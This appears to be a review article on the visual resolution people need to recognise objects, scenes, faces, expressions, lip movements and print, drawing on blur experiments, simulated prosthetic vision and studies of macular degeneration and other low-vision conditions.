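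Most objects take up only a small part of the picture. One that spans a tenth of the picture's width is about three pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image, too few to show its shape. Blur also removes surface texture that could help identify fur, cloth or leaves. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* reports that images of natural textures became harder to distinguish from noise as blur increased.

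In Torralba's study, viewers of 32 × 32 pixel pictures named four or five objects per scene with 80 per cent accuracy, including some that were unrecognisable when shown alone. The blog post describes a sink that covered about 8 × 4 pixels. It looked like a pale smudge on its own, but a viewer labelled it correctly in the picture of a bathroom.

Nobody had told the viewer that the room was a bathroom. The likely explanation is that the layout suggests a type of room, which makes some objects more probable than others, and each object that fits makes the viewer more confident about the room. Probability theory describes the second step as

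$$P(\text{object}\mid\text{pixels},\text{scene})\propto P(\text{pixels}\mid\text{object})\times P(\text{object}\mid\text{scene})$$

if the object's appearance does not depend on the scene. Suppose a smudge looks equally like a sink, a pillow or a sheet of paper. Without context, and if all three are equally common, the chance that it is a sink is one in three. If a sink is 20 times as likely as either alternative at that spot in a bathroom, the chance rises to 20 in 22, or 91 per cent.

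Context can mislead people in the same way. In one demonstration, viewers of a blurred picture confidently describe a street with cars and buildings, but the sharp version shows that the "buildings" are pieces of furniture pasted into the street. Larson and Loschky cite several studies in which knowing the scene helped people recognise objects, but also one that disputes this. Researchers disagree partly about whether context improves what people see or only what they guess. People probably identify a smudge of 32 pixels largely by guessing.

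The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how predictable rooms are as well as how much the pixels show. Viewers also chose which objects to label, so the figure does not count the ones they left out. Someone looking for their keys can't choose an easier object, and knowing the type of room may not help much because keys may be anywhere in the house.

### Finding furniture in a two-tone world

Simulated prosthetic vision tests recognition under harsher conditions. In *Recognition of a Virtual Scene via Simulated Prosthetic Vision*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2017) had 20 students use a mouse and keyboard to search a virtual hall and two virtual offices on a screen for a sofa, a chair, a desk and a plant. Software reduced the view to pure black and white, then to a coarse grid of dots. The students had up to two minutes to identify objects, and a sound played when they bumped into something.

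The view was about 50 degrees wide, so the formula gives the acuity equivalent to each grid:

| Grid | Equivalent logMAR | Objects recognised | Average time | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.97 | 51% | 92 s | 10 |
| 48 × 48 | 1.80 | 86% | 43 s | 3 |
| 64 × 64 | 1.67 | 97% | 19 s | 1 |

Accuracy improved most between 32 and 48 dots across. Collisions also fell over this range, which fits the earlier maze experiment by Cha and colleagues, in which students walked at nearly normal speed with dots 72 minutes of arc apart. Here the dots were 94 minutes apart with 32 across and 62 minutes apart with 48. Doors were easier to recognise than furniture. Even with 32 × 32 dots, the students recognised doors on 96 per cent of attempts when entering a room and 89 per cent when leaving.

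Zhao and colleagues changed the shapes, sizes and positions of the objects each time to prevent students from learning them, so some of the improvement between grids may come from easier layouts. They also chose students who had a good sense of direction or knew this type of video game, so other people might have bumped into more things.

In a second test, the students had to tell which room of a house they were in. They could not do this with 32 × 32 dots. They identified 66 per cent of rooms with 48 × 48 dots, 80 per cent with 64 × 64 and 86 per cent with 128 × 128, though the last increase could be due to chance. Their average time fell from 115 seconds with 48 × 48 dots to 68 seconds with 64 × 64 and 45 seconds with 128 × 128.

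These results look much worse than Torralba's, since his viewers needed only 32 × 32 pixels to identify a type of scene. The main reason is probably the loss of colour and shading. A 32 × 32 colour picture with the usual 256 levels per colour takes 24,576 bits to store, while a 64 × 64 grid of black and white dots takes only 4,096. Black and white dots also hide the gradual changes in brightness that show where walls and floors are. Zhao and colleagues report that students had to identify at least one or two objects before they could name the room. Without colour and shading, they could no longer rely on the layout.

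### Enlarging the object

In *Optimization of Visual Information Presentation for Visual Prosthesis*, Guo, Yang and Gao (2018) showed sixteen volunteers still pictures as grids of soft grey dots. One everyday object took up most of each picture, spanning 12 to 14 degrees of a view 20 degrees wide.

The researchers compared two ways of processing the pictures, both of which used software to find the object and emphasise its edges. One left the object at its original size and darkened the background. The other removed the background and enlarged the object to fill the grid. The table gives the equivalent acuity and the number of dots across the object at its original size, assuming the object spans 13 degrees.

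| Grid | Equivalent logMAR | Dots across the object | Score, original size | Score, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2.18 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 × 16 | 1.88 | 10 | 14% | 35% |
| 24 × 24 | 1.70 | 16 | 54% | 64% |
| 32 × 32 | 1.57 | 21 | 81% | 83% |
| 48 × 48 | 1.40 | 31 | 90% | 92% |
| 64 × 64 | 1.27 | 42 | 96% | 96% |

These scores are somewhat generous, because volunteers got half marks for describing an object's shape or features without naming it, and they had seen a list of the objects beforehand. A score of 50 per cent could mean that volunteers described every object but named none. Objects with simple shapes were harder to name than those with complicated outlines, presumably because many things are roughly round or rectangular.

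Enlarging the object more than doubled the score with 16 × 16 dots but made almost no difference with 32 × 32 or more. One sentence in the paper says the original size gave better results overall, but the scores and the paper's discussion both support enlargement. Enlargement most likely helped by putting more dots on the object, though removing the background could also have helped.

But the number of dots on the object only partly explains the scores. Volunteers scored 54 per cent when an object was shown at its original size in the 24 × 24 grid, but only 35 per cent when it was enlarged to fill the 16 × 16 grid, although it spanned about 16 dots in both cases. The background may have provided useful context at the original size. The software's mistakes in finding objects also probably did more harm in the enlarged pictures, where any part of the object that the software missed disappeared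 completely.

People with real implants can also recognise objects from coarse images under favourable conditions. Stingl and colleagues placed four pieces of white tableware, chosen from six types, around a plate on a black cloth. Eight patients with the Alpha-IMS implant could detect, locate and name more of them with the implant switched on than off. At home, some could make out cutlery, telephones, door knobs and washbasins. Most of these patients could not complete the acuity test, but the objects they were looking for were often familiar and had strong contrast.

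### Pixels on the scene and pixels on the object

The size of the whole image is therefore a poor guide to which objects people can recognise in it. *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time* measures blur in cycles per object, which is separate from the acuity of the eye. The equivalent for an image is the number of pixels across the object. If the object spans φ degrees and the pixels are evenly spaced, this number is

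$$n=N\,\frac{\varphi}{W}\approx\frac{60\,\varphi}{\text{MAR}}$$

A mug 8 cm wide spans 4.6 degrees from 1 m away, which is only about 6 pixels across at logMAR 1.65. From 30 cm away, it spans about 20 pixels, with the same acuity and the same number of pixels in the view.

This helps to explain why Zhao's students recognised 86 per cent of objects with 48 × 48 dots, equivalent to logMAR 1.80, while Guo's volunteers recognised only 54 per cent at a similar acuity, logMAR 1.70. The students were looking for large furniture and could approach it. From 3 m away, a sofa 2 m wide spans about 35 of the 48 dots. In the coarsest grid, the students' accuracy also roughly followed the likely size of the objects: 74 per cent for the sofa, 58 per cent for the desk, 45 per cent for the chair and 28 per cent for the plant.

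Letters provide even clearer evidence. PRIMA patients had an average acuity of 20/417 without zoom, but Holz and colleagues report that with zoom and other image enhancements they could read print as small as 20/42. The implant had the same 378 pixels throughout, so the gain came mainly from spreading each letter over more of them. However, zooming in reduces how much of the scene fits on the implant. At ten times magnification, a chip that covers about 7 degrees of the visual field shows only 0.7 degrees of the world.

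How well people recognise an isolated object usually depends on the number of pixels across it. Guo's results suggest that they need about 20 pixels for reasonably reliable recognition and about 30 to score 90 per cent. Colour, smoother pictures or helpful surroundings could reduce these figures. Recognising the type of scene depends on the number of pixels across the whole view, and 32 are often enough if the picture is in colour.

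The next table applies the 20-pixel estimate to a camera with a 60-degree view and objects 3 m away. The object sizes are typical values.

| Object | Width | Angle from 3 m | Equivalent logMAR | Pixels across the whole view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 2 m | 37 degrees | 2.0 | 33 |
| Chair | 50 cm | 9.5 degrees | 1.5 | 126 |
| Kettle | 20 cm | 3.8 degrees | 1.1 | 314 |
| Mug | 8 cm | 1.5 degrees | 0.7 | 785 |

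A camera with barely enough resolution to identify the sofa would record the mug as less than one pixel. A viewer might still guess that a pale dot on a kitchen table is a mug, but the same dot could be an egg cup or a crumpled napkin.

Guessing from context helps least on a crowded shelf, where Starke and colleagues' participants often wanted help, because the setting makes every jar there equally likely. A jar 7 cm wide spans 4 degrees from 1 m away, so putting 20 pixels across it requires 300 pixels across a 60-degree view, equivalent to an acuity of about logMAR 1.1. That might be enough to distinguish a jar from a bottle, but telling apart jars of the same shape depends on how many pixels cover their labels.

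## Recognising people, expressions and speech

Faces all have the same parts in the same places, so telling them apart depends on small differences. In a conversation, a person may also want to see whether someone is there, how they feel, where they are looking, and what their lips and hands are doing. Researchers have measured the detail needed to recognise identity, expression and speech, but have done much less work on gaze and gestures.

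Noticing a person probably takes the least detail. An adult 1.7 m tall spans almost 10 degrees from 10 m away. If 20 pixels along the body are enough, as they usually are for household objects, an acuity of about logMAR 1.5 should let someone tell that the shape is a person. In an informal online test, people could usually tell faces from other things even in pictures 6 pixels wide and 7 high.

### Cycles per face

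Researchers often describe the detail visible in a face in cycles per face, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit across it at the finest visible scale. *Why is it easier to identify someone close than far away?* (Loftus and Harley, 2005) uses this unit to explain why distance acts like blur. It assumes that a person with normal sight sees nothing finer than about 30 cycles per degree. From 43 feet (13.1 m), a face spans about 1 degree, so the finest visible detail is 30 cycles per face. At four times that distance, the face spans a quarter of a degree and the limit drops to 7.5 cycles per face. At ten times the original distance, the limit is 3 cycles per face, and any feature smaller than a third of the face disappears.

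Poor acuity lowers the limit in the same way. For a viewer at a distance of *d* metres, the finest visible detail is roughly

$$\text{cycles per face}\approx\frac{30}{\text{MAR}}\times\frac{13.1}{d}=\frac{393}{\text{MAR}\times d}$$

Someone with 20/200 acuity sees about as much detail in a face 2 m away as someone with 20/20 acuity sees in a face 20 m away.

Loftus and Harley tested whether distance and blur are interchangeable. In their first experiment, 24 students looked at a face on a distant screen, shrunk to the size it would appear at distances from 21 to 318 feet. A nearby screen showed 41 large versions of the same face, blurred to different degrees, and the students chose the one that seemed to contain the same amount of information. In three further experiments, people tried to name celebrities whose pictures were either shrunk or blurred. The theory fitted both tasks very well,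 although the best-fitting blur filters for the two tasks differed in scale by a factor of about 0.75.

The idea came from a criminal trial in Alaska, where Loftus was an expert witness. A man had identified several attackers he saw from about 450 feet away. At that distance, the formula gives less than 3 cycles per face. According to the University of Washington, the jury convicted two men on this evidence, but an appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because jurors had run their own vision tests outside the courthouse.

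### Familiar faces and strangers

People need little detail to recognise a face they know. *Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which viewers recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces blurred to the equivalent of 7 × 10 pixels, without being told whose faces to expect. Performance stopped improving at 19 × 27 pixels, or about 13.5 cycles from the top of the face to the bottom. This is within the range of 8 to 16 cycles per face that several other researchers consider most important for recognition.

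At 7 × 10 pixels, an eye is a dark smudge at best, so viewers probably rely on how the parts of the face are arranged. People combine those parts so strongly that, in a demonstration described by Sinha and colleagues, joining the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another makes both people hard to recognise. Sliding the halves apart makes recognition easy again. Some features survive blur better than others. Eyebrows are large and dark, and in one experiment, removing them from photographs of celebrities impaired recognition more than removing the eyes. Colour helps most when the shape of the face is unclear. As resolution falls, people also rely more on the hair and the outline of the head.

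Fine edges alone are much less useful. Viewers recognised 47 per cent of faces from drawings that showed only contours, compared with 90 per cent from the original photographs. A device that sends only outlines could therefore make people harder to recognise than one that sends a blurred picture with all its shading.

Sinha and colleagues report that people do poorly at matching two different photographs of someone they don't know. People watching low-quality surveillance video recognised close colleagues much better than people they seldom met, and police officers with forensic experience did badly unless they knew the person. Hiding the face in these videos greatly reduced recognition, while hiding the body or gait made only a small difference.

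One possible reason is that people have seen a friend's face from many angles and in many kinds of light, so they know which differences to ignore. With a single photograph of a stranger, they can't tell whether a dark patch is a deep-set eye or a shadow. Sinha and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know whether the number of views explains the effect. Familiarity also helps when faces are blended rather than blurred. Isabelle Bülthoff and colleagues blended several faces into one picture, and people could identify a face that made up only about an eighth of the blend. They did best with family and friends, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *How Little Information Do We Need to Recognize a Face?*.

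Two different tests give similar estimates of how much detail strangers' faces require. *Face Recognition in the Elderly* (2005) reports on 572 people with an average age of 78, who had to name standard faces and their expressions from pictures of different sizes. The researchers converted the smallest size each person could recognise into the distance at which a real face would look that small. This distance fell with age and averaged 8.0 m in the group that did best. For someone with 20/20 acuity, 8 m corresponds to about 49 cycles per face. In the Salisbury study, people matched photographs of strangers' faces that were 3.2 degrees tall, and most people with acuity worse than about logMAR 0.3 had trouble. That limit corresponds to 48 cycles per face. The agreement is partly luck, since the tests defined failure differently and many older people see less well than 20/20. But both figures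 are more than three times the 13.5 cycles at which recognition of familiar faces stopped improving.

Strangers become gradually harder to recognise as distance increases. PsyPost describes research by Lampinen and others in which correct identifications fell by 0.55 percentage points for every extra yard between the witness and the person. False identifications rose by 0.44 points per yard, as witnesses became more willing to say they had seen someone before. Over 40 extra yards, that is 22 points fewer correct identifications and about 18 points more false ones.

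Hupin, de Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Visual acuity thresholds for human face identity recognition*, looked for a threshold in brain activity instead. They blurred the vision of 12 sighted adults in steps between logMAR 0 and 1.3, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp while strangers' faces flashed at a steady rate, with the identity changing at regular intervals. If the brain distinguishes the faces, its activity has a rhythm that matches the changes.

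This rhythm first appeared reliably in the group at logMAR 1.0, although only half the participants had a significant response individually. It became stronger as acuity improved to 0.7, then levelled off. The result shows that the brain can register a change of identity at fairly low acuity, but not that participants could have picked the person out later. These acuities apply only to the face size Hupin and colleagues used, which their conference abstract does not give. If the faces appeared as large as real ones seen from 2 m, logMAR 1.0 would correspond to about 20 cycles per face and 0.7 to about 39, not far below the estimates from the other two tests.

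### Is expression harder to see than identity?

Studies of people with low vision have produced conflicting results on whether expressions are harder to recognise than identity. ARVO's *Critical viewing distances for low vision people* (2024) describes an experiment by Yingzi Xiong and others with 19 participants, 11 of whom had macular degeneration. The researchers measured the farthest distance at which participants could match faces on a screen and recognise their emotions. Participants had to be closer to recognise emotions. But in 1991, Mark Bullimore and colleagues showed photographs of faces to people with macular degeneration and found that expression was easier to recognise than identity.

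A study of glaucoma seems to support Xiong, but only weakly. *Glaucoma Affects Viewing Distance for Recognition of Sex and Facial Expression* reports that people with this disease, which usually damages the outer visual field first, had to be 2.59 m closer than people without it to tell whether a face was male or female, and 3.64 m closer to recognise its expression. However, these are differences from the control group. If people with normal sight could recognise expression from farther away than sex, the same proportional loss would shorten the distance for expression by more metres, even though expression would be the easier task.

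Lane, Rohan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 21 Australians with macular degeneration for *Impacts of impaired face perception on social interactions and quality of life*, and some said the ability to see expressions was among the first things they lost. But on a standard questionnaire, where 100 means no difficulty, the same group averaged 56 for seeing how people react to what they say and 32 for recognising people they know. This is probably because the question about recognition concerns people across a room, while the one about reactions concerns people close enough to talk to. In Wu's survey, which used the same distance for faces and smiles, the thresholds were nearly identical.

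The tasks in the two experiments also differed in ways that could reverse the order. Xiong's participants had to match faces, so they could compare hairlines and head shapes without remembering anyone. Naming a face also requires memory, and Bülthoff's participants did better when they could see the original pictures than when they relied on memory. Identity should therefore seem easier in a matching task than in a naming task. In *Face recognition in age related macular degeneration*, Tejeria, Harper and colleagues asked 30 participants to recognise familiar faces and to spot which face had a different expression. A person can do the second task by noticing any patch that looks different, without knowing what the expression means.

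The choice of expressions matters at least as much. A broad smile may expose a strip of teeth 1 cm high, which spans 17 minutes of arc from 2 m away and should be visible at about logMAR 1.2. A 3 mm drop of the eyebrows spans only 5 minutes of arc from the same distance, and seeing it takes an acuity of about logMAR 0.7. A test with only happy and neutral faces could therefore be much easier than one that includes worry or mild annoyance. Similarly, four people who look very different are easier to tell apart than four young men with short hair.

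Research on spatial frequency does not settle whether recognising expressions takes finer detail than recognising faces. *Exploring the spatial frequency requirements of audio-visual speech using superimposed facial motion* (Shiller, Kroos and colleagues, 2003) cites earlier work suggesting that people recognise faces mostly from coarse detail but may need finer detail for expressions. Other experiments found that people use much the same range for both, about 5 to 20 cycles per face. The results make most sense if the difficulty of each task varies. An obvious expression is probably easier to recognise than a stranger's identity, while a subtle one is harder to recognise than a friend's.

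### Lips, eyes and hands

Seeing a talker's face makes speech easier to understand in a noisy place, even when the image is quite blurred. When people listen to sentences over other voices, a blurred video of the talker helps as much as a sharp one if it keeps detail up to about 7.3 cycles across the width of the face. At 3.7 cycles the video still helps somewhat, but at 1.8 cycles it makes no reliable difference. Alsius, Wayne and colleagues (2016) note that earlier research also found fine detail unnecessary when sound is available, though people differ in how much they benefit from seeing the talker.

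Lip-reading without sound takes more visual detail than lip-reading to help understand speech in noise. In an early experiment, people identified vowels from silent pictures of a mouth, and they did worse when the pictures had fewer than 32 × 32 pixels. If a 32 × 32 picture covers 8 cm of the face, each pixel is 2.5 mm wide, about a quarter of the width that is enough for speech in noise. Square pixels may have made the task harder than smooth blur would have. But sound is probably the main reason for the difference, because a listener who has heard most of a word needs only a rough idea of how the mouth moved.

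This helps explain why participants in Xiong's experiment could still detect visual speech at six feet (1.8 m), a normal distance for conversation, even though they had difficulty with identity and emotion. However, detecting that someone is speaking is easier than lip-reading. About half of the people whom Lane and colleagues interviewed reported problems with seeing speech. One, who had an acuity of 6/9.5 (20/32), had trained in lip-reading because she was partly deaf, but now found it very difficult.

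Geometry gives only a rough estimate of the acuity needed to see where someone is looking. The coloured part of the eye sits about 12 mm from the eye's centre of rotation, so it moves about 6 mm sideways when someone turns their eyes by 30 degrees to look at a neighbour. From 2 m away, that shift covers 10 minutes of arc, which corresponds to an acuity of logMAR 1.0. A 10-degree turn moves it only 2 mm, and seeing that requires about logMAR 0.6. Viewers may manage with worse acuity than this, because they can sometimes see shifts smaller than their MAR and because most people turn their heads as well as their eyes, but they may need better acuity if the eyes are in shadow. In the interviews, 52 per cent of participants mentioned problems with gaze. One could not tell whether someone across a table was looking at him or at another person.

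Hands are larger, so most gestures should need less detail. A waving hand 10 cm wide spans almost 3 degrees from 2 m away, which is easily visible at logMAR 2.0. Counting raised fingers about 18 mm wide takes about logMAR 1.5 at the same distance. Neither estimate covers sign language, in which small differences in hand shape and movement can change the meaning.

The next table converts these estimates into acuities, assuming a face 23 cm tall and 16 cm wide. The first five rows use results from experiments on viewers, and the rest are calculated from feature size alone.

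| What the viewer has to do | Detail needed | logMAR at 1 m | At 2 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise over half of familiar faces | 23 mm | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Recognise familiar faces as well as possible | 8.5 mm | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Name or match strangers' faces | 2.4 mm | 0.9 | 0.6 | -0.1 |
| Get the full benefit of seeing speech in noise | 11 mm | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Lip-read vowels without sound | 2.5 mm | 0.9 | 0.6 | -0.1 |
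| See a broad smile | 10 mm | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| See slightly lowered eyebrows | 3 mm | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| See the eyes turn 30 degrees | 6 mm | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Count fingers | 18 mm | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The values for familiar faces indicate that recognition needs less detail than Wu's survey suggests, even after correction. This is unsurprising, since the viewers in the experiments had normal contrast sensitivity and looked at clear photographs that lacked only fine detail.

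A picture with just enough detail to give the full benefit of seeing speech puts about 15 × 21 pixels on the face. Viewers recognised more than half of the people they knew at only 7 × 10 pixels, so a camera using the higher resolution to follow a conversation might hide the speaker's identity from strangers, but probably not from friends and colleagues. Software may need more or less detail than people do to identify someone.

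### Making blurred faces easier to recognise

A blurred face can become easier to recognise when it looks smaller. Yuan, Wu and Oruc (2024), in *Physically blurred faces are more recognizable at a distance*, showed 12 people pictures of celebrities behind a sheet that scattered light. Viewers recognised 66 per cent of the faces from 1 m and 60 per cent from 35 cm. Ten of the 12 did better from 1 m.

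Long, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Face recognition and the blur paradox*, repeated the experiment with 44 people, a stronger diffuser and four distances. Accuracy rose gradually from 54 per cent at 1.6 m, where the faces were 10.4 degrees wide, to 71 per cent at 10 m, where they were 1.7 degrees wide.

In both experiments, the diffuser stayed in front of the screen, so the picture had the same number of cycles per face at every distance. When the blur comes from the viewer's own eyes, stepping back reduces that number, so the results do not mean that someone with low vision should step back to recognise a friend. They apply to pictures that are already blurred, such as those from a low-resolution camera, and suggest that enlarging such a picture to fill a screen may make the people in it harder to recognise.

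One explanation is that the remaining detail may be easier to see from far away. Loftus and Harley note that people are most sensitive to low-contrast patterns at around 3 cycles per degree, and a pattern with 5 cycles across the face has 0.5 cycles per degree in Long's nearest condition and 2.9 in the farthest. But sensitivity varies much less between coarse and fine patterns when their contrast is high, and Loftus and Harley also describe an experiment with filtered faces in which viewing distance mattered only for the finest detail.

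The other explanation is that people are better at seeing a face as a whole when it is fairly small. *Holistic processing for faces operates over a wide range of sizes* (2009) reports that this ability peaks when a head looks as large as it would from 2 to 10 m away, and drops steeply at closer distances. That makes sense if people mostly identify someone as they approach, and look at individual features once a conversation starts. Long's faces went from well above this range to well within it. Seeing the face as a whole should also matter more in a blurred face, because blur removes individual features but leaves their arrangement. Neither experiment was designed to separate the two explanations.

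Software can also exaggerate whatever makes a face unusual, for example by lengthening a chin that is already long. In earlier experiments, such caricatures improved recognition of degraded faces by 6 to 14 per cent. *Caricaturing faces to improve identity recognition in low vision simulations* (McKone, Robbins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a fully automatic version works. Forty students rated how different the two faces in each pair looked. Half saw blurred faces and half saw faces shown as grids of dots, like those from a visual implant. Caricatures based on 68 automatically placed points were about half as effective as those based on 147 points placed by hand, but preparing 26 faces by hand had taken one person about three months.

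Exaggerating facial features could help people who use smart glasses with a sharp camera and a magnified display. It is less promising for a camera that records only coarse images, because the software has to locate the features accurately first.

### When acuity is good but faces are unclear

Lane and colleagues' participants were aged 66 to 92, with acuities from 6/7.5 (20/25) to 6/190 (20/630). All had trouble recognising both faces and expressions. Almost half said they could not see faces properly even from 1 to 2 m away, including three of the eight with mild vision loss. A woman with an acuity of 6/9.5 had recently failed to recognise her son when he was within a yard or two.

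According to the formula, she should have seen about 250 cycles per face from 1 m away, many times more than anyone needs. Lane and colleagues suggest that letter charts understate the problem because much of the information in a face has low contrast, such as the boundary between the nose and the cheek. Her acuity for low-contrast letters was only 6/19, but even that would give her about 120 cycles per face, so lost contrast cannot fully explain the problem.

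A more likely cause is damage to part of the central visual field. A person may read small letters with a surviving patch of retina too small to take in a whole face. A patch covering 2 degrees shows a circle 3.5 cm across from 1 m away, about enough to see one of the other person's eyes. The area around the circle may be missing or distorted. The woman who did not recognise her son described a mouth that went up on one side and eyes that kept disappearing. Lane and colleagues also found that six of the participants with mild vision loss had severe loss in their other eye, which may sometimes have interfered with the better eye's vision.

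Eye movements can make this worse. Medical Xpress' *Why do age-related macular degeneration patients have trouble recognizing faces?* (2013) reports that William Seiple and others found that people with macular degeneration, unlike people with normal sight, tend not to look at the eyes, nose and mouth. In *The Effect of Age-Related Macular Degeneration on Components of Face Perception*, Logan, Gordon and Loffler (2020) measured how different two faces had to be for people to tell them apart. People with macular degeneration were 1.75 times less sensitive than others to differences between whole faces. They were 2.33 times less sensitive to differences in the eyes, nose, mouth and eyebrows, but only 1.56 times less sensitive to differences in the hairline and head shape.

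Across a group, acuity is still a good predictor of how well people tell faces apart. Logan and colleagues found that people with poorer acuity and contrast sensitivity had much more trouble doing so. In a study by Dinesh Venugopal and colleagues, reported by Healio (2024), acuity and contrast sensitivity together explained 75 per cent of the variation in how well people told faces apart in dim light. The study included people with central or peripheral vision loss, and such a strong relationship is easier to find in a group with a wide range of sight. Some individuals may still do far worse than their acuity suggests. Interviews by Lane and colleagues show that such people exist but not how common they are, because the study recruited only people who already had trouble with faces.

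*Characterization of Field Loss Based on Microperimetry Is Predictive of Face Recognition* compared 12 people with central vision loss and 12 people with normal sight, and found that a map of the damaged area of the retina helped predict who had difficulty recognising faces. The location of the damage may matter more than its size. *Face Recognition Characteristics in Patients with Age-Related Macular Degeneration* used a virtual-reality headset to test people, and found that they recognised more faces if the very centre of the retina was intact. Of two people with equally large areas of damage, only the one with an intact centre and better acuity recognised the face. The link between the size of the damaged area and face recognition was too weak to be statistically reliable in this small sample.

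Brain damage or abnormal brain development can also cause trouble with faces. *Impaired face identity discrimination in individuals with cerebral visual impairment* describes people with vision problems from these causes. Some have normal acuity but struggle to recognise people in groups or to interpret expressions.

The blur experiments are a better guide to how much detail a camera needs than these patients' experiences, because cameras do not have a hole in the middle of their view. The patients' difficulties show what can happen when parts of a face are missing or misplaced, a problem that better resolution elsewhere in the picture may not fix.

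### What people lose socially

When people can't see a face clearly, they use other clues. In the interviews, 91 per cent of participants said they used voices, 62 per cent body shape, 43 per cent the way someone walks, and 38 per cent hair. Most of the visual clues are large enough to survive blur, but they are less reliable than faces. One woman failed to recognise her husband after he lost weight, and one man did not recognise a fellow churchgoer after she cut off her long curly hair. Just over half of participants said their methods did not always work.

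Mistakes can offend people who do not realise how little someone with low vision sees. One participant walked past an acquaintance at a craft group without noticing her, and the acquaintance shouted at her for not speaking. To avoid this, some participants smiled at everyone, but more waited for others to speak first. Waiting can seem unfriendly, and people who see them walk around a room without difficulty may suspect them of exaggerating their sight loss. More than a third of participants worried that others thought they were faking.

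Missing an expression causes other misunderstandings. One participant thought a doctor was angry with her until her daughter explained that he had been smiling and making jokes. Others did not know when a listener was bored or what had made everyone laugh. Groups were especially hard because people had to work out who was speaking, to whom, and how the others were reacting, all within a second or two.

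About three-quarters of the 21 participants in Lane and colleagues' study said that trouble seeing faces had reduced their quality of life, and 48 per cent had become less willing to socialise because of it. The group was small and selected for having this problem, but the figures suggest that Starke's video recordings, in which few people asked for help recognising someone, understated how much faces matter. When Lane and colleagues first asked which activities had become harder, only 38 per cent of participants mentioned faces, compared with 81 per cent who mentioned reading. When asked directly, 15 said that seeing other people's faces was highly important to them.

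Two-thirds of participants considered identity more important than expression, and 10 per cent thought the opposite. Most (71 per cent) said they would use software that spoke the names of people nearby. Lane and colleagues point out that a spoken name could drown out the person approaching, and that a running commentary on everyone's expressions would be impractical. More participants (90 per cent) were willing to try smart glasses that made faces clearer.

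## Reading, signs and driving

Reading made up almost half the tasks that Starke and colleagues' participants recorded, and few everyday tasks need finer detail. One reason is that publishers save space and money by favouring the smallest print that people with normal sight can read at full speed, according to Legge in *Reading Digital with Low Vision*. The lowercase x in a newspaper is about 1.45 mm tall, only 2.5 times the height of the smallest letter that someone with 20/20 acuity can make out at 40 cm. Wu's survey also found that both newsprint and street signs required fairly good acuity, with thresholds of 0.32 for newsprint and 0.51 for street signs.

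Readers can guess some letters from the rest of the sentence, but this doesn't make up for much lost detail. In *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility*, Legge, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 young adults with normal sight. In Courier, the most legible of five typefaces, they could read sentences in letters about a quarter smaller than the smallest they could name on a letter chart. Part of this difference may come from how the two tests work. Context helps much less with a price, a phone number or an unfamiliar name.

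### How large print has to be

Researchers often test reading with the MNREAD chart, which has 19 60-character sentences in steadily smaller print. A tester times the person reading each sentence aloud. Their reading acuity is the smallest print they can read at all, and their critical print size is the smallest they can read at full speed. Below the critical print size, their speed drops steeply. Acuity reserve is the ratio of the print size someone is reading to their reading acuity.

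These print sizes also have logMAR values. An x-height of 5 minutes of arc, or 0.58 mm at 40 cm, is logMAR 0. From their tests with blurred text, Xiong and colleagues derived a formula for critical print size:

$$\text{critical print size}=0.65+0.95A-0.21C$$

Here *A* is the reader's acuity in logMAR and *C* is their contrast sensitivity. For a reader with an acuity of 1.0 and a contrast sensitivity of 1.0, the critical print size is 0.65 + 0.95 − 0.21, or logMAR 1.39. At 40 cm, this requires an x-height of

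$$0.58\times10^{1.39}\approx14\text{ mm}$$

That is roughly 80-point type, whereas large-print books rarely use type larger than 20-point. The formula for reading acuity is the same except that it starts with 0.30, so the smallest print this reader can read has an x-height of about 6.4 mm. Fluent reading therefore requires print about 2.2 times that size, a ratio called the acuity reserve.

The next table repeats the calculation for other readers, using contrast sensitivities typical for their acuities. The last column gives the distance at which newsprint would reach the critical print size.

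| Acuity (logMAR) | Contrast sensitivity | Critical print size (logMAR) | x-height needed at 40 cm | Distance for newsprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 2.3 mm | 25 cm |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 4.9 mm | 12 cm |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.39 | 14 mm | 4 cm |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 30 mm | 2 cm |

Few people can focus at 4 cm without a strong lens, so the last two readers need a magnifier or a screen. Clinicians can estimate the magnification more simply with Kestenbaum's rule, described in *Vision Rehabilitation is Part of AMD Care*, which sets the minimum at the reciprocal of the Snellen fraction, or 10 times for 20/200. The table gives almost the same answer for newsprint, because magnifying it ten times gives a reader with 20/200 acuity the same acuity reserve that a reader with normal sight has without magnification.

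For an individual, either method gives only a starting point. Loh, Prem-Senthil and Constable (2023), in *Visual acuity and reading print size requirements in children with vision impairment*, tested 47 children, most of whom had involuntary eye movements. Distance acuity explained 27 per cent of the variation in critical print size among children with moderate impairment, but did not reliably predict it among those with mild or severe impairment. Each group had at most 17 children and covered a narrow range of acuities, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The results still suggest that schools should measure a child's critical print size directly.

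### Detail per letter

Researchers blur text to find out how much detail readers need in each letter. They measure this detail in cycles per letter, which works like cycles per face. In 1985, Legge and others found that reading speed increased as the text included finer detail, up to 2 cycles per letter, and then levelled off. Kwon and Legge (2012) repeated the test with digital filters in *Spatial-frequency requirements for reading revisited*. Seven people with normal sight read sentences shown one word at a time in the same place on a screen, which allows much faster reading than a page does.

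Readers managed 116 words a minute when the text kept detail only up to 0.8 cycles per letter. At 2.5 cycles per letter they read 790 words a minute, about as fast as with sharp text. Kwon and Legge estimated that speed levels off at 1.34 cycles per letter. They tried a different filter and a different way of presenting the text, but neither explained why the earlier estimate was higher.

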